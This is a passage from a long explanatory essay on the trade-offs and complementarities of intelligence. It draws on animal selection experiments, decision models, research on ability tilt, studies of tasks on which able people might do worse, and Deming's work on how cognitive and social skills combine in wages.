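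The trade-off also appears in adult flies under ordinary laboratory conditions, not only in hungry larvae. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies from populations selected for learning lived about 15% shorter lives than unselected flies, although just as many of their eggs grew into adults. Young flies from populations selected for long life learned almost 40% less well than their controls, though the gap disappeared with age. Since the link appears whichever trait is selected, it is unlikely to be an accident of breeding. The trade-off involving food also appears in both directions. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies became worse learners as their populations adapted to poor food.

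Better learning doesn't always bring such a visible loss. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Females fed on pupae for an hour on blue or yellow paper, and a day later entered a T-shaped maze with one colour at each end. After ten generations of breeding from quick learners, the share choosing the colour they had fed on rose from about 62% to 67%.

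The quick learners were as large as unselected wasps, stored as much fat and had as many offspring. The researchers tested their memory over five days and found it better than that of the unselected wasps on three days and no worse on the other two. Their estimated risk of dying at any given time was 22% higher, but the margin of error ran from 12% lower to 69% higher. The experiment could therefore have missed a drop in lifespan as large as the one in flies.

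Liefting and colleagues also stopped selecting some of the wasps for learning. After 22 generations, those wasps still learned better than the controls, though not as well as wasps that were occasionally selected. If better learning had greatly reduced fitness, the advantage would probably have disappeared sooner, so they concluded that it reduced fitness only slightly.

### Guppies with larger brains

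Because a guppy's brain can't be weighed while it is alive, the researchers who bred guppies for brain size let each pair produce young before killing and dissecting the parents. They then kept the young of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, they started with three groups of 75 pairs and bred three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021) reported in *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size* that the lines differed in brain mass by 9% after two generations and 15% after five.

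Females from the large-brained lines did better on a learning task. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed larger brains make better learners, but Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their original interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A single task is weak evidence, since a bolder or hungrier fish might also do well on it. However, large-brained males did better in a later test, and large-brained fish also chose mates more accurately. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better among predators, while brain size made no difference to males' survival.

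The large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Fong and colleagues also list a weaker innate immune response and a shorter lifespan among the drawbacks. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and they didn't make up for the smaller gut by digesting food more efficiently. These losses appeared in laboratory tanks, so they don't depend on the dangers of life in a stream.

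The main comparison was between large-brained and small-brained lines, so it can't show how much of the difference is a loss in the large-brained lines and how much is a gain in the small-brained ones. Not everything got worse as brains got bigger, since in males the genes for a larger brain were associated with more developed sexual traits.

Fong and colleagues then bred some lines of guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which is important for learning in fish, and other lines for a smaller one. After four generations, the telencephalon was about 10% larger in the first group than in the second. No other brain region shrank, although we would expect one to if skills competed strongly for brain tissue. The fish with larger telencephalons also had no fewer young in their first brood, and the estimate was slightly higher for them.

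A larger telencephalon may still harm some skills. *Executive functions and brain morphology*, a study of cichlid fish, notes that guppies with large telencephalons often do better when researchers switch which option brings a reward. But the cichlids it tested did better at a detour task, which requires holding back from the direct route, if they had smaller telencephalons and a larger optic tectum, the region that handles vision. These correlations only hint at a trade-off because the fish differed in many ways.

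Other animals may make different trade-offs for a larger brain. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that our ancestors had enough energy for bigger brains because their guts shrank, was wary of extending the result beyond guppies. She wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

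### Why aren't people cleverer already?

Researchers won't breed people for intelligence to see what they lose, so the case for a human trade-off relies partly on an evolutionary argument. Geneticists have improved the memory of mice by making them produce more of one receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The change seems small, yet biologists don't know of any wild population that has it. If it were simply an advantage, it should have spread through wild mice long ago. The change therefore presumably does some harm, and the same may be true of changes that would make people more intelligent.

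Childbirth involves a similar physical trade-off. A wider pelvis would make births safer but walking on two legs less efficient, so women's hips stay narrow relative to a baby's head.

The argument for a trade-off depends on diminishing returns. Suppose our ancestors had 100 units of brain tissue to divide between memory and attention, and each contributed the square root of its share to their survival. An even split gives √50 + √50, or 14.1. Moving 20 units from attention to memory adds 1.3 to memory's contribution and takes 1.6 from attention's, leaving 13.8. At the best split, any move loses more than it gains. But if memory starts with only 20 units, the same move raises the total from 13.4 to 14.1. So the argument works only if evolution had already brought people close to the best balance.

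Some psychologists see signs that greater mental ability involves trade-offs. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people alert, has improved performance among people with lower IQs but not among those with higher ones, as we would expect if people with higher IQs already had about the right amount of focus. Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed limitless to the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because each change of expression confused him. Neither example is strong evidence. The drug may simply make up for something that the lower scorers lack, without impairing their other abilities, and one man's case can't show that an exceptional memory causes trouble with faces.

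The first of two good replies to the evolutionary argument is that disadvantages that mattered to our ancestors may hardly matter now. Del Giudice and Crespi report that the brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy at rest and up to 65% of a child's, and they think food shortages during development limited the evolution of larger brains in mammals. An adult who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest uses about 300 of them on her brain. If a brain 10% larger used 10% more energy, it would need another 30 a day, or about a third of a banana. That could be fatal in a famine, but most people in rich countries already eat more than they need. Surgeons can also now deliver a baby whose head is too large for its mother's pelvis, though a caesarean has its own risks.

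Natural selection also favors traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so the balance it produces between intelligence and other traits may not be the best one for a person who wants to understand physics and have one child.

The other reply is that some of the differences in intelligence come from harmful mutations, which lower ability without giving anything in return. Suppose a new mutation slightly disturbs brain development, so that carriers have 1% fewer children on average. In a population of constant size, one carrier leaves 0.99 carriers in the next generation, 0.99² in the one after, and so on. The total is

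1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/0.01 = 100

About a hundred people will therefore carry the mutation before it disappears. New mutations keep arising, so the population will always have some. A person with fewer of them could be both cleverer and healthier than average.

This reply weakens the argument that higher intelligence must bring some loss, but it doesn't show that any particular improvement has no downside. A drug or an edited gene might repair damage in one person and upset a good balance in another. Researchers would have to look for side effects in each case, well beyond the ability they were trying to improve.

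### Does intelligence change the trade-offs people face?

Del Giudice and Crespi's framework covers conflicts within the mind and between mind and body. For each conflict, we can ask whether intelligence gives a person better options or only affects which option she picks. Economists call the set of best available combinations a frontier. A student who slows down to avoid mistakes moves along her frontier, while one who learns to answer both faster and more accurately moves it outward.

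The models of decision-making in which people gather noisy evidence bit by bit show the difference clearly. In a simple version, a person answers a yes-or-no question when the evidence for one side reaches a threshold a. If the evidence arrives at an average rate v and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

average time = (a/v) × (e^(va) − e^(−va)) / (e^(va) + e^(−va))

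Suppose Colin gathers evidence at a rate of 1 and Ruth at 1.5. With a cautious threshold of 1, Colin is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds, while Ruth is right 95% of the time and takes 0.60. If both lower the threshold to 0.5, Colin is right 73% of the time and takes 0.23 seconds, while Ruth is right 82% of the time and takes 0.21. Each has to give up accuracy to go faster, but Ruth is both faster and more accurate than Colin at either threshold.

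Intelligence seems to work like Ruth's advantage. Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon (2010) fitted a more detailed model of this kind to people's answers on three tasks and found that IQ had a large effect on the quality of the evidence people gathered. Del Giudice and Crespi add that people with less processing capacity may face steeper trade-offs, giving up more accuracy for the same gain in speed.

Their review covers several other conflicts, and the evidence about intelligence is much patchier for most of them.

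| Trade-off | What a person gives up | What goes with higher g |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against accuracy | Time, to make fewer mistakes | Better options for both |
| Exploring against using what one knows | A reliable gain now, for the chance of finding something better | More exploring, perhaps because each search is more useful |
| Memory against computation | Storage space, to avoid working out the same answer again | Larger working memory and faster processing |
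| Stability against flexibility | Quick switching, to resist distraction | Unclear |
| Simple against complex rules | A close fit to past cases, to avoid learning from noise | Unclear |
| Specialising against staying broad | Competence in many areas, for excellence in one | More uneven abilities |

Intelligence moves people along a frontier between sure rewards and exploring new options. Someone choosing a restaurant, for example, can go back to her favourite or try a new one. More intelligent people tend to spend longer sampling new options, so they give up some sure rewards. But if they learn more from each new option, their frontier may also have moved outward.

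Stability means keeping a goal despite distractions, while flexibility means dropping it when circumstances change. A person can stay on task by keeping the goal constantly in mind, or by waiting for an interruption and then correcting for it. Constant attention protects better against distraction, but it uses more working memory and is less flexible. Ruth might use it to finish a complicated case in a noisy office, but not notice that a new document makes her whole approach wrong. A larger working memory would make constant attention easier to sustain, but that alone wouldn't show whether she could also switch faster.

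Energy is the most surprising case. People with higher IQs tend to show less neural activity and burn less glucose while solving problems, especially easy ones, even though more accurate signals between neurons use more energy. Del Giudice and Crespi suggest that the condition of the brain's wiring explains this. Intact, well-insulated fibres carry clearer signals for less energy, and people with such fibres tend to score higher. Each brain still faces a trade-off between signal quality and energy, but some brains are in better condition than others. This fits the reply about harmful mutations, since damage to the fibres would make thinking worse and increase the energy it uses.

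### Does a gift for maths come at the expense of words?

Some psychologists look for trade-offs by comparing a person's scores on two tests, usually maths and verbal. They call the difference ability tilt. Someone who scores 650 in maths and 580 in verbal on a university entrance exam has a maths tilt of 70 points.

Coyle, Snyder and Richmond (2015), in *Sex differences in ability tilt*, measured tilt on three American exams, the SAT, ACT and PSAT, and found that maths tilt and verbal tilt were both correlated with specific abilities. In this research, maths tilt goes with better results on other maths tests and worse results on other verbal tests, and verbal tilt does the reverse. Coyle and colleagues interpret this pattern as support for investment theory, here the idea that students who put more time into one subject have less for the other.

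In *Spurious Correlations in Research on Ability Tilt* (2022), Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues argued that the subtraction may produce this pattern by itself. If M and V are the maths and verbal scores, both on a scale with the same spread, and X is some third test, the correlation between tilt and X is

(r_MX − r_VX) / √(2 − 2r_MV)

where r_MX is the correlation between M and X, and so on. Suppose two maths tests correlate at 0.8, two verbal tests also correlate at 0.8, and any maths test correlates with any verbal test at 0.6. Maths tilt then correlates with a second maths test at 0.2/√0.8, or +0.22, and with a second verbal test at −0.22. Yet people who are better at maths are clearly better with words in this example. The negative number appears only because a verbal test resembles another verbal test more than it resembles a maths test.

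A student who scores 130 in maths and 120 in verbal has a maths tilt, and one who scores 95 in maths and 100 in verbal has a verbal tilt, but the first is much better with words. Tilt measures the gap between a student's two scores, and it doesn't show whether neglecting the lower skill caused that gap.

Defenders of tilt replied that it predicts some outcomes even after taking one of its two ingredients into account. In *Still spurious* (2025), Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne answered that this extra prediction comes from the other ingredient. Suppose success in an engineering course depends on 3 × maths + 1 × verbal. We can rewrite this as

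3 × (maths − verbal) + 4 × verbal

Tilt now has a weight of 3 after accounting for verbal scores, the same weight that maths had before, although the data have not changed. Evidence from twins that tilts are modestly heritable does not show a trade-off either. If genes affect maths and verbal ability somewhat differently, they will also affect the gap between the two, even if neither skill ever limited the other.

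*Tilt Increases at Higher Ability Levels* (Coyle, Minnigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with higher g have larger tilts, towards either maths or verbal ability. Subtracting one score from the other is less likely to produce this pattern, because if the two scores followed a bell curve with equal spreads, the size of the gap would be unrelated to the total. The result fits with evidence that abilities are less strongly correlated among more able people. Still, a student who scored 140 in maths and 120 in verbal would have a larger tilt than one who scored 105 and 95, and she would be better at both.

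Sorjonen and colleagues' criticism means that tilt isn't evidence of how much time spent on maths harms verbal ability. It may still do some harm, since a student who does equations every evening probably reads fewer novels. Measuring that harm would take an experiment like the one with the advisers' training hours.

### When one mental skill costs another

The selection experiments mostly found physical losses, such as shorter lives, smaller guts and fewer young. The clearest trade-off between two mental skills comes from different experiments on flies. Liefting and colleagues cite earlier work in which breeding for one of two lasting forms of memory made the other worse. They found no such loss in their own wasps, so improving one form of memory doesn't always worsen a closely related one.

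The best human example is London's taxi drivers, who memorise the city's layout before they get a licence. Del Giudice and Crespi cite a comparison with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers had a larger back part of the hippocampus and a smaller front part, and they were worse at learning new spatial information. People with unusual brains might be more likely to become taxi drivers, so this comparison alone can't show that training caused the differences. But Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed trainees for about four years. Those who qualified gained tissue at the back of the hippocampus and got better at judging where London landmarks were relative to one another, but they got worse at recalling a complicated drawing. Trainees who failed showed no such brain change.

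This loss is real but narrow. After years of extremely specialised study, the drivers became worse at a related kind of spatial memory, but there is no sign that they became worse at reasoning or dealing with people. The loss also came from training one skill, whereas someone with a higher g does better on many tests at once. Nobody has shown that a high g itself makes any broad mental ability worse.

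When people have enough to eat, the main thing they give up to become more able is usually time. The trainees spent years learning the streets, and they also lost whatever else they might have learned in that time, even where no test measured this.

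## Are there tasks on which more able people do worse?

Even if a high g doesn't weaken any broad ability, it could be a handicap on particular tasks. Researchers have proposed more realistic examples than the wrong-answer maths test, from learning, exams, politics, investing and games of strategy.

Suppose Ruth does better than Colin on most tasks, but not on a new one. The new task might not use her strengths, so she and Colin do equally well. She might also score badly because she is pursuing a goal the researcher isn't scoring, such as winning an argument. Her ability is a disadvantage on the task only if she wants the same result as Colin and does worse at getting it because she is more able.

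### Categories that are hard to put into words

DeCaro, Thomas and Beilock (2008), in *Individual differences in category learning*, asked 71 students to sort pictures into two categories, A and B, by trial and error. Each picture showed one or two symbols on a yellow or blue background. The symbols were either circles or squares, and either red or green. In the easy version, a single feature decided the category, so circles might go in A and squares in B. In the hard version, three of the four features each counted as +1 or −1, and a picture belonged in A if the total was above zero.

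The researchers expected a good working memory to be a disadvantage in the hard version. According to the theory they used, people can learn categories by consciously testing rules, which takes working memory, or by gradually absorbing which answers go with which pictures. The hard version has no simple rule, so someone good at testing rules might persist with them too long.

The results seemed to confirm this. The researchers counted how many pictures each student needed to see before getting eight right in a row. Students with more working memory needed fewer in the easy version (a correlation of −0.24) and more in the hard one (+0.27). Because working memory is closely related to general ability, the hard version looked like a task on which more able people do worse. However, working memory accounted for only about 7% of the differences between students in that version.

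Tharp and Pickering (2009), in *A note on DeCaro, Thomas, and Beilock (2008)*, questioned whether the students who passed had learned the hard categories. Someone who looks only at the colour of the symbol will be right three times out of four, because one of the three features agrees with their total that often. At that rate, the average number of pictures needed for a run of n correct answers is

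(1/0.75ⁿ − 1) / 0.25

By this calculation, a run of eight would take 36 pictures, so a student with a crude rule would probably pass long before the 200 pictures ran out. A run of sixteen would take 395.

DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009), in *When and how less is more*, tested this objection to their own work. They compared 16 students in the top quarter for working memory with 14 in the bottom quarter, using both standards.

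| Average number of pictures needed | High working memory | Low working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version, 8 right in a row | 16 | 24 |
| Hard version, 8 right in a row | 97 | 73 |
| Easy version, 16 right in a row | 27 | 35 |
| Hard version, 16 right in a row | 168 | 201 |

The students with less working memory were faster in the hard version only under the looser standard. Under the stricter one, hardly any of them passed before the task ended at 208 pictures, so nearly all of them scored 208. They relied on a rule about one feature in about half of the task, compared with about a third for the other group. They had settled on a rough rule while the others were still trying out complicated ones, rather than absorbing the categories sooner, as the original theory predicted.

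Larger studies found that working memory helps with both kinds of category. In *Working Memory Does Not Dissociate Between Different Perceptual Categorization Tasks*, Lewandowsky, Yang and colleagues (2012) tested students in Taiwan with striped patches that varied in tilt and stripe spacing and were hard to memorise individually. Some categories depended on only one of these features, while others required students to combine both. Working memory correlated at 0.52 with learning either kind among 109 students, and at 0.44 in a second study of 119. These estimates remove measurement error, so the correlations between raw test scores were lower. But in both studies, a model in which working memory had no effect on the harder-to-describe categories fitted the data significantly worse.

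Five years later, *More is generally better* (2017) reported two experiments with 160 people in total. Participants with more working memory were more accurate on one kind of category and no less accurate on the other.

### Losing an advantage under pressure

Beilock and Carr (2005) asked people to do mental arithmetic with and without pressure. The task, called modular arithmetic, was to judge whether equations such as 51 ≡ 19 (mod 4) are true (DeCaro and Beilock, 2010, *The Benefits and Perils of Attentional Control*). This one is true because the difference between 51 and 19 is 32, which is divisible by 4. Problems with larger numbers are harder because people have to hold the result of the subtraction in mind while they divide.

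The researchers created pressure by offering money for improvement, saying that a partner would lose out if the participant failed, and filming the session. Without pressure, people with more working memory did better on the hardest problems. Under pressure they lost this advantage, while people with less working memory did about as well as before. The usual explanation is that worrying takes up working memory. People with more of it tend to rely on demanding methods that fail when they are distracted, whereas people with less of it use shortcuts that are less accurate but less affected by distraction.

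Gimmig and colleagues (2006) found a similar pattern with abstract reasoning puzzles. Sattizahn, Moser and Beilock (2016) found that the drop in performance occurred mainly among people with good working memory who were poor at ignoring distractions, so good working memory alone doesn't make people choke.

This loss is real, but it is relative to how the same people do when calm. Suppose Ruth solves 90% of hard arithmetic problems in a quiet room and 80% in front of a camera, while Colin solves 80% in both. Pressure hurts only Ruth, but she never does worse than Colin. An employer who tested them only under pressure would wrongly conclude that they are equally good at arithmetic, which matters if the job is done at a quiet desk.

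### Politically charged numbers

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic gave 1,111 American adults made-up results from a trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of those who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. But many people conclude that the cream works, because 223 is the largest number. Some participants saw the columns the other way round, and others saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

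People who were better with numbers were more likely to read the skin cream data correctly. With the gun data, their answers were also more divided by politics. Partisans who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among partisans who were bad with numbers, the gap was 25 points. The researchers suggested that people who can do the calculation tend to do it only when their first impression is politically unwelcome.

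Polarisation can be wider among more numerate people even if they read data more accurately. Suppose less numerate partisans are right 45% of the time when the correct answer suits them and 20% when it doesn't, while more numerate partisans are right 75% and 30% of the time. The gap between the two cases is 45 points for the more numerate group and 25 for the less numerate, yet the more numerate group is more accurate in both cases.

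The researchers also argued that biased reading can serve a person's interests. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the crime rate, but disagreeing with her friends may hurt her. So if the effect is real, it would mostly be a case of ability helping people stay loyal to their group instead of being accurate.

Skill with numbers may not increase the political divide. The original study split 1,111 people among four versions of the table, then divided them by politics and skill with numbers, so the groups it compared were small. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, committing to their analysis in advance, and didn't find that being good with numbers increased the divide. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

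A broader finding, that myside bias has little relation to cognitive ability, has held up better. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinions. Stanovich and West (2007) asked 1,484 students to rate claims that some of them might find unwelcome, as smokers might with claims about the harms of smoking. In eight comparisons between groups such as smokers and non-smokers, they found very little evidence that students with higher cognitive ability were less biased. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing studies that measured the bias in several other ways.

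Intelligence therefore seems neither to cause myside bias nor to do much to prevent it. Clever people sometimes seem more stubborn than others, perhaps because they find better arguments for their mistakes and so are harder to talk out of them, even when they are no more biased.

### Rare and large losses

*Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?* cites a study of trading during the dot-com bubble, when technology share prices soared in the late 1990s and then collapsed. According to the paper, smarter people earned more, were less likely to suffer large losses, entered the market earlier, and stopped entering once it peaked. The paper uses this evidence against Taleb's claim that IQ is a poor guide to how people handle rare, extreme outcomes.

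This description fits research on Finnish investors by Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa. Of Dollars and Data's *Are Smarter People Better Investors?* describes a chart in their paper that shows how each IQ group moved in and out of shares during the bubble.

Finland requires men to do military service, and the army gives conscripts a 120-question test of maths, words and logic. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011), in *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, matched these scores with the men's daily shareholdings and trades from 1995 to late 2002. Most men had taken the test years before they traded, so trading experience couldn't have raised their scores.

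The high scorers made fewer common mistakes. They were less likely to hold losing shares while selling winning ones, and less likely to buy what other small investors had just been buying. More than 20% of their purchases were at the share's lowest price in a month, compared with about 16% for low scorers. After the researchers accounted for wealth, high scorers' portfolios earned at least two percentage points a year more than those of men with below-average scores. The gap rose above four points when the researchers included differences in when people were in the market.

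*Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (2009), an earlier version of the paper, reports a larger difference. A portfolio of the shares that the top 4% of scorers had bought the day before would have beaten one based on below-average scorers' purchases by about 11% a year. Nobody held that portfolio, though. Most of the advantage of each purchase was gone after a month, so people who kept their shares for years gained much less.

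High scorers also took less unnecessary risk. A companion study, summarised by the CFA Institute (2012), found that the variance of investors' returns rose by 3.5% for each step down the army's nine-point scale, so the lowest scorers' returns had about 32% more variance than the highest scorers'. Low scorers earned less for the risk they took, mainly because they diversified their investments less well.

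So Taleb was wrong about ordinary investors, at least in Finland in those years. The sample included more than two years of a falling market, and more able investors did better. But it covers only one crash, and people who simply own shares can't lose more than they put in, whereas Taleb worries most about bets that bring steady profits for years and then ruin the person who made them.

Suppose a trading strategy earns 10% a year but carries a 5% chance each year of losing everything. The chance of lasting eight years is 0.95⁸, or 66%. About two thirds of traders using it would look brilliant in an eight-year sample, and studying them would reveal little about how well they understood the risk.

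The best anecdote for Taleb's side is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included the Nobel laureates Myron Scholes and Robert Merton. It lost more than $4 billion in a few months in 1998 after betting with huge amounts of borrowed money. This doesn't show that cleverer people are worse at judging rare risks, because there is no similar fund run by less able people to compare it with. But it does suggest that banks lend more to people with impressive reputations, so ability can put people in a position to lose a great deal without making them worse at judging the odds.

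### When other people know you're clever

A commenter on tailcalled's post cited an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, that being smart can be a disadvantage in games where everyone could gain by cooperating.

Suppose many people meet in random pairs every round, and each person either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each. If one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim loses 10. If both cheat, they get nothing. Someone publishes the results of half of the meetings, apparently chosen at random, and people refuse to cooperate with anyone known to have cheated an honest player. Cheating gains one extra point now but brings an even chance of losing two points in every later round, so it isn't worth the risk if players care enough about future rounds.

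Now suppose a few smart players can predict which results will be published, and everyone knows who they are. They gain by cheating whenever nobody will find out. An ordinary player who cooperates with a smart one therefore gets 2 points half the time and loses 10 the other half, an average of −4. If he cheats instead, he gets 3 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1.5. He may therefore cheat every smart player from the start, and the smart player will respond by cheating him too.

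A smart player and an ordinary player then both get nothing when they meet. Two smart players cooperate in the published rounds and cheat in the rest, so they average 1 point a round. If one player in ten is smart, the smart players average 0.1 points a round and the ordinary ones 1.8. Everyone got 2 before the smart players gained their talent.

The smart players do worse because the others know about their talent. One who passed for ordinary would average 2.5 points, getting 2 when the result was published and 3 when it wasn't. Extra information can likewise hurt a player in games against other people, but the game theorist Abraham Neyman proved that it can't lower her payoff in equilibrium if the others don't know she has it. The statistician David Blackwell showed that it also can't hurt someone who makes a decision alone, since she can always ignore it.

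A three-way duel puzzle popularised by the mathematics writer Martin Gardner shows that this can also happen with physical skill. Three people take turns shooting, in an order chosen by lot, until one is left. Ann never misses, Bob hits 80% of the time, and Cat hits 50%. Ann and Bob shoot at each other, since each is the other's greatest threat, and Cat deliberately misses until one of them is dead.

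Ann has a 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.6 chance of surviving her fight with Bob. Cat then gets the first shot at the survivor. Overall, Cat is the most likely to survive despite being the worst shot, with a 52% chance, compared with 30% for Ann and 18% for Bob.

It isn't clear how often this happens outside puzzles. A smart player who foresaw the others' suspicion would want to promise never to cheat, and would do well if they believed him. One commenter on tailcalled's post speculated that intelligent people tend to be more altruistic because they have to reassure others with visible sacrifices. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had groups of students play repeated games of this kind, and the groups with higher intelligence scores ended up cooperating more. However, the students had no secret knowledge of when they could get away with cheating, so the experiment didn't test Wei Dai's version.

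### How rare are real reversals?

Reversals are rare when people work alone towards a goal they all understand, and none of these cases is an established example. DeCaro and colleagues' looser standard came closest, because it rewarded people who quickly settled for a rough answer. We might expect more reversals where thinking harder leads people away from a simple method that works.

West and Stanovich (2003) tested more than 1,500 students on tasks like guessing which of two lights will come on next, and found that those who chose the better strategy had higher cognitive ability on average. Suppose the left light comes on 75% of the time, at random. Someone who always guesses left will be right 75% of the time. Many people instead guess left about three quarters of the time and right the rest, perhaps because they are looking for a pattern, and are right only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of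 the time. The finding is evidence against the idea that more able people do worse on these tasks because they look harder for patterns that aren't there.

A researcher who suspects that more able people do worse on a task can check whether they still do when the standard is stricter or the task is longer. If they do, she can hide each person's ability from the others involved. If the disadvantage then disappears, it comes from how other people react, and the more able person may be able to avoid it by earning their trust.

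## Does intelligence raise the value of a person's other skills?

The LessWrong reader who objected that intelligence is more effective in combination with other skills was claiming complementarity. That was true of Ruth and Colin by construction. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in real pay, job performance, practice and childhood, and have found it in some cases but not others. The answer often depends on the scale used.

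### Pay and social skill

Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, used a survey that followed a representative sample of Americans who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. He took their scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test as a measure of cognitive skill. For social skill he averaged how outgoing people said they were, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they had joined at high school, and whether they had played sports there. He then estimated

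log of hourly wage = a + b × cognitive + c × social + d × (cognitive × social)

with adjustments for age, year, region, race and gender. Both skills have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so d measures complementarity on the logarithmic scale.

The estimates were 0.206 for b, 0.049 for c and 0.019 for d. A difference of 0.01 in the logarithm of pay is roughly 1%, so one standard deviation of cognitive skill went with about 20.6% more pay among people with average social skill. The figure was about 22.5% among people one standard deviation above average in social skill and about 18.7% among those one standard deviation below.

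To see the same result in money, suppose a worker with average skills earns $20 an hour.

| | Average social skill | Social skill one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average cognitive skill | $20.00 | $21.00 |
| Cognitive skill one standard deviation higher | $24.58 | $26.30 |

Cognitive skill adds $4.58 an hour to the pay of a worker with average social skill and $5.30 to the pay of a more sociable worker. Of the 72-cent difference, 23 cents would appear even if the two skills did not interact in log wages, because a given percentage is worth more on a higher wage. If two skills both raise pay and are complements in logarithms, they must also be complements in dollars. Deming found complementarity on both scales, and it was stronger in dollars.

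The estimate is fairly fragile. When Deming adjusted for years of education, d fell to about 0.010, with a standard error of 0.006, so chance could plausibly explain it. But the adjustment may be too strict. If people with both skills stay in education longer because they gain more from it, adjusting for education removes part of the complementarity.

Deming worried that his tests of cognitive and social skill might both be noisy measures of one underlying ability, which could create a false interaction. To check, he added a third measure, built from questions about self-esteem and how much control people felt they had over their lives. If a single ability explained everything, this measure should also have interacted with cognitive skill. The interaction was 0.008, or 0.001 after adjusting for education, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Deming concluded that the complementarity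 "holds only for cognitive skills and social skills". That is too strong, because the gap between the interaction for social skill (0.010) and the one for the third measure (0.001) is about as large as its uncertainty.

### Trading tasks

Deming also offers a reason why the two skills should be complements. Suppose Ruth writes legal letters quickly but is slow at benefit calculations, and Colin is the reverse. Both get more done if Ruth writes his letters and he does her calculations. But they have to explain the cases to each other, and misunderstandings waste some of the work. In Deming's model, social skill reduces this waste.

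Each worker has a social skill S between 0 and 1. When two workers trade tasks, the fraction of the work that survives is S₁ × S₂, so 0.9 and 0.8 would give 72%. A second quantity, θ, describes how much the workers' relative strengths vary from one task to another. The share of tasks that each of them keeps doing alone is

−ln(S₁ × S₂) / θ

People trade more tasks when their strengths differ more, which makes social skill more valuable in jobs with varied tasks. Suppose a third of the work people trade is lost, and θ measures how much their strengths differ. The share of tasks they don't trade is then 41% when θ is 1 and 20% when θ is 2.

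For two equally able workers with θ equal to 1, Deming's formulas imply that trading tasks raises output by 9% over working alone if a third of the traded work is lost, and by 28% if none is. Two advisers who could each help ten people a month alone would each go from 10.9 to 12.8 by perfecting their social skills, a gain of 1.9. Advisers twice as able would go from 21.8 to 25.7, a gain of about 3.9. The abler pair gains more from social skill because they have more to trade.

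In percentage terms, however, both pairs gain the same amount. Deming points out that his model makes the skills complements in dollars but not in logarithms. His mechanism alone therefore cannot explain the positive figure of 0.019 in the wage data. Something else may contribute, such as employers promoting people who have both skills.

Other results fit the model better. People with more social skill tended to work in less routine jobs, which presumably have more varied tasks. When people moved into jobs that demanded more social skill, pay rose more than twice as much for those one standard deviation above average in social skill as for those at the average. The gain rose even more steeply with cognitive skill. Deming found that pay rose with these moves, whereas we would expect people to accept lower pay if they took sociable jobs simply because they enjoy company.

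### Has the combination become more valuable?

Weinberger's *The Increasing Complementarity between Cognitive and Social Skills* (2014) compared Americans who were high school seniors in 1972 with those who were seniors in 1992. She reported that the growing demand for cognitive skills had benefited only people who were strong in both cognitive and social skills (UC Santa Barbara, *Smart and Socially Adept*).

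In an earlier version of the paper, Weinberger (2010) measured cognitive skill by maths scores and social skill by playing sports or leading activities such as clubs and student publications. She compared white men's weekly earnings seven years after high school. Those who had been leaders earned about 5% more than their classmates in 1979 and about 10% more in 1999. She left out other groups because their opportunities had changed too much over those twenty years for a fair comparison.

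Weinberger's "increasing complementarity" means that the premium for having both skills grows faster than the premium for having either one. The skills can still be substitutes. Suppose maths skill alone adds $100 a week, social skill alone adds $100, and the two together add $150. Each skill adds only $50 for someone who already has the other, so they are substitutes. If the premium for both then rises to $180 while the others stay the same, complementarity has increased by her definition, but the skills are still substitutes. Her finding is about the direction of change, so it doesn't by itself tell us whether the skills were complements, meaning that the cross-partial derivative was positive, in either year.

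Deming also compared people aged 25 to 33 in the late 1980s and 1990s with people of the same age between 2004 and 2012. One standard deviation of social skill was associated with 2.0% higher pay in the earlier group and 3.7% in the later one. The figure for cognitive skill fell from 20.3% to 15.1%. Social skill became more valuable by itself, but the interaction between the two skills was 0.006 in the earlier group and 0.002 in the later one, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

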